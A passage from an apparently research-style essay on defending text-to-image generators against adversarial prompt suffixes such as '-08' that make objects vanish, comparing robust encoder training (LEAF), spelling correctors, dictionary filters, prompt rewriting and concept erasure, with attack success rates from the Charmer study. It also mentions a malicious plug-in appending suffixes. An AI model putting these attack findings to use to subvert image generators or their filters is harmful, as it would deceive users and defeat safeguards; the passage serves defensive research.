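The kind of edit matters at least as much as the number of edits. The code for the no-new-words rule accepts only edits that break words, so LEAF teaches the encoder to cope with damaged words, such as "m!n", but not to keep an intact "man" in the embedding when a separate string follows. The image tests use the same rule, so they provide little evidence about suffixes. Their CLIP scores can also fail to reflect the loss of a single object.

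LEAF may still help, because a suffix changes the summary vector and LEAF trains the encoder to hold that vector steady. An independent test by Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, also suggests that the training generalises beyond the edits it used. They ran 190 video searches with several CLIP encoders, altered the wording of each search, and measured how much the ranking of about a million video frames changed.

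The LEAF version of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, the encoder family behind Stable Diffusion 2.1, was among the most stable encoders tested when queries had typos or altered punctuation. The punctuation changes included adding a full stop to the end of a query, which is about as close to an adversarial suffix as these tests come. The hardened encoder was still highly sensitive to paraphrases and to queries cut down to keywords.

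Evidence from text classifiers is less encouraging. In the 2024 Charmer study, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on single-character edits. The success rate of character attacks fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, but the success rate of an attack that replaces whole words stayed at 95.2%. Training against one kind of change can therefore leave a model just as exposed to another. This result may not apply to a suffix of keyboard characters, which isn't a word replacement. The LEAF paper did not study attacks on tokens, on the grounds that they often change a sentence's meaning.

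None of these studies tests a LEAF encoder against a suppressing suffix. The encoders are publicly available, so the experiment would need few resources. Researchers would have to search for new suffixes against the hardened encoder, using the masked cosine, and count the pictures in which the man is missing and the snake remains. Reusing "-08" would not be enough, because the earlier search selected it for the original encoder and almost any retraining might stop it from working.

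They could also train on suffixes directly, by having the inner attack add five characters to the end of each caption. This would sharpen the conflict between robustness and meaning, because five characters can spell "horse", and an encoder that learned to ignore them would miss a request for a horse. Limiting the training suffixes to digits and punctuation would avoid most words, but might teach the encoder to ignore the "747" in "Boeing 747".

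### Correcting the spelling

A service could instead clean up the prompt before it reaches the encoder. It has to do this after the last point where someone else can add text, or a malicious plug-in could append its suffix to the cleaned prompt.

At least one study has tested spelling correction on image generators. In *ProTIP*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) added random typos to 36 prompts, such as "daog" for "dog", and tested three free tools (Autocorrect, Pyspellchecker and Gramformer) that corrected the prompts before they reached Stable Diffusion. They estimated how often the images still matched the original prompt as well as they did without the typos. The tools generally helped, and Autocorrect helped most.

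Random typos are a much milder test than a suffix found by search. For one prompt, even without a corrector, 347 of 400 misspelled versions had no statistically detectable effect on how well the images matched the prompt. The method also discards any typo that moves the CLIP embedding too far, because it treats a large move as a change of meaning. Suppression searches target such large moves, so the test would exclude many of the strings they find.

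A corrector may also find nothing to correct in "-08", which contains no letters. The Charmer study found that allowing attackers a wider range of characters weakened two defences for text classifiers, a spelling corrector and a "robust encoding" that gives similar spellings the same code. The attacker was first limited to lowercase English letters and one change per word, and could not alter short words or the first and last letters of longer words. Under these limits, the attack succeeded 70.3% of the time against the corrector and 1.0% against the robust encoding. Allowing other characters, such as digits and punctuation, raised the rates to 99.2% and 98.1%. With no restrictions, the attack succeeded every time against both defences.

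The defences also reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary film reviews, from 92.4% to 88.5% with the corrector and to 83.9% with the robust encoding. In an image prompt, errors are most likely with unusual names, product codes and foreign words. A corrector could replace these with common English words, and the user might then get a picture of something else.

### Deleting or rewriting strange text

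A stricter filter would delete every string that isn't in a dictionary. It would remove the "-08" from "A snake and a young man -08" and restore the original prompt, a result that no encoder training can guarantee. It would also remove most strings of random keyboard characters. But it would miss suffixes made of real words, and none of the studies above measures how well such a filter works on an image generator.

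The filter would badly damage legitimate prompts. It would delete "F-16" and "R2-D2", along with many surnames and place names. With an English dictionary, it would also remove most of a prompt in Polish or Turkish. Adding dictionaries for other languages would help, but it would also give the attacker more short strings that count as words.

Deleting only the unlisted strings that change the embedding a lot wouldn't distinguish "-08" from the name of a castle, because a meaningful name should change the embedding a lot too. It would be safer for the service to show the user the suspicious string and ask whether it belongs in the prompt, though this wouldn't work in an unattended process.

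A language model could use context to recognise "F-16" as an aircraft and drop "-08" as a stray fragment. It could also misread "-08" as a year or a model number and add something to the scene to match. DALL-E 3 already rewrites prompts, but the published attacks on it don't compare results with and without the rewriting, so they don't show whether it protects against suffixes.

Rewriting prompts can cause problems even when nobody is attacking. In Tran and Rossetto's tests, paraphrases and synonyms disturbed CLIP's rankings more than typos did, so a faithful rewrite could still change the picture. A language model might also replace a rare name with a more familiar one, or lose a distinction when it translates a prompt into English. A user who typed a product code on purpose would need a way to turn rewriting off.

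### Why an encoder trained for erasure is no defence

Researchers working on concept erasure also retrain text encoders and say this makes them robust, but by "robust" they mean that unwanted content stays out of the image. In TEA, Farashah and colleagues pair prompts such as "a topless woman in garden" and "a woman in summer dress in garden". A second network predicts from each token's vector which kind of prompt it came from. Training adjusts the encoder until the second network can no longer distinguish the two kinds, while a further loss term keeps the embeddings of the harmless prompts close to their original values.

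If someone used TEA to erase young men, the unaltered prompt "A snake and a young man" would produce much the same embedding as "A snake". The encoder would then suppress the young man in every such prompt, as the suffix "-08" does in one. LEAF does the opposite, moving the embedding of an altered prompt back towards the content its writer asked for. There is also no particular reason to expect an encoder trained to erase nudity to keep the young man when a suffix disrupts the prompt.

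Safety training can make an encoder slightly harder to disrupt as a side effect. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested SafeCLIP, an encoder designed to avoid sexual and other unsafe images, with Stable Diffusion 1.5. After two edits, its images scored 23.75, compared with 22.96 for the original encoder and 25.23 for LEAF. After one edit, they scored 27.43, just below the original's 27.53.
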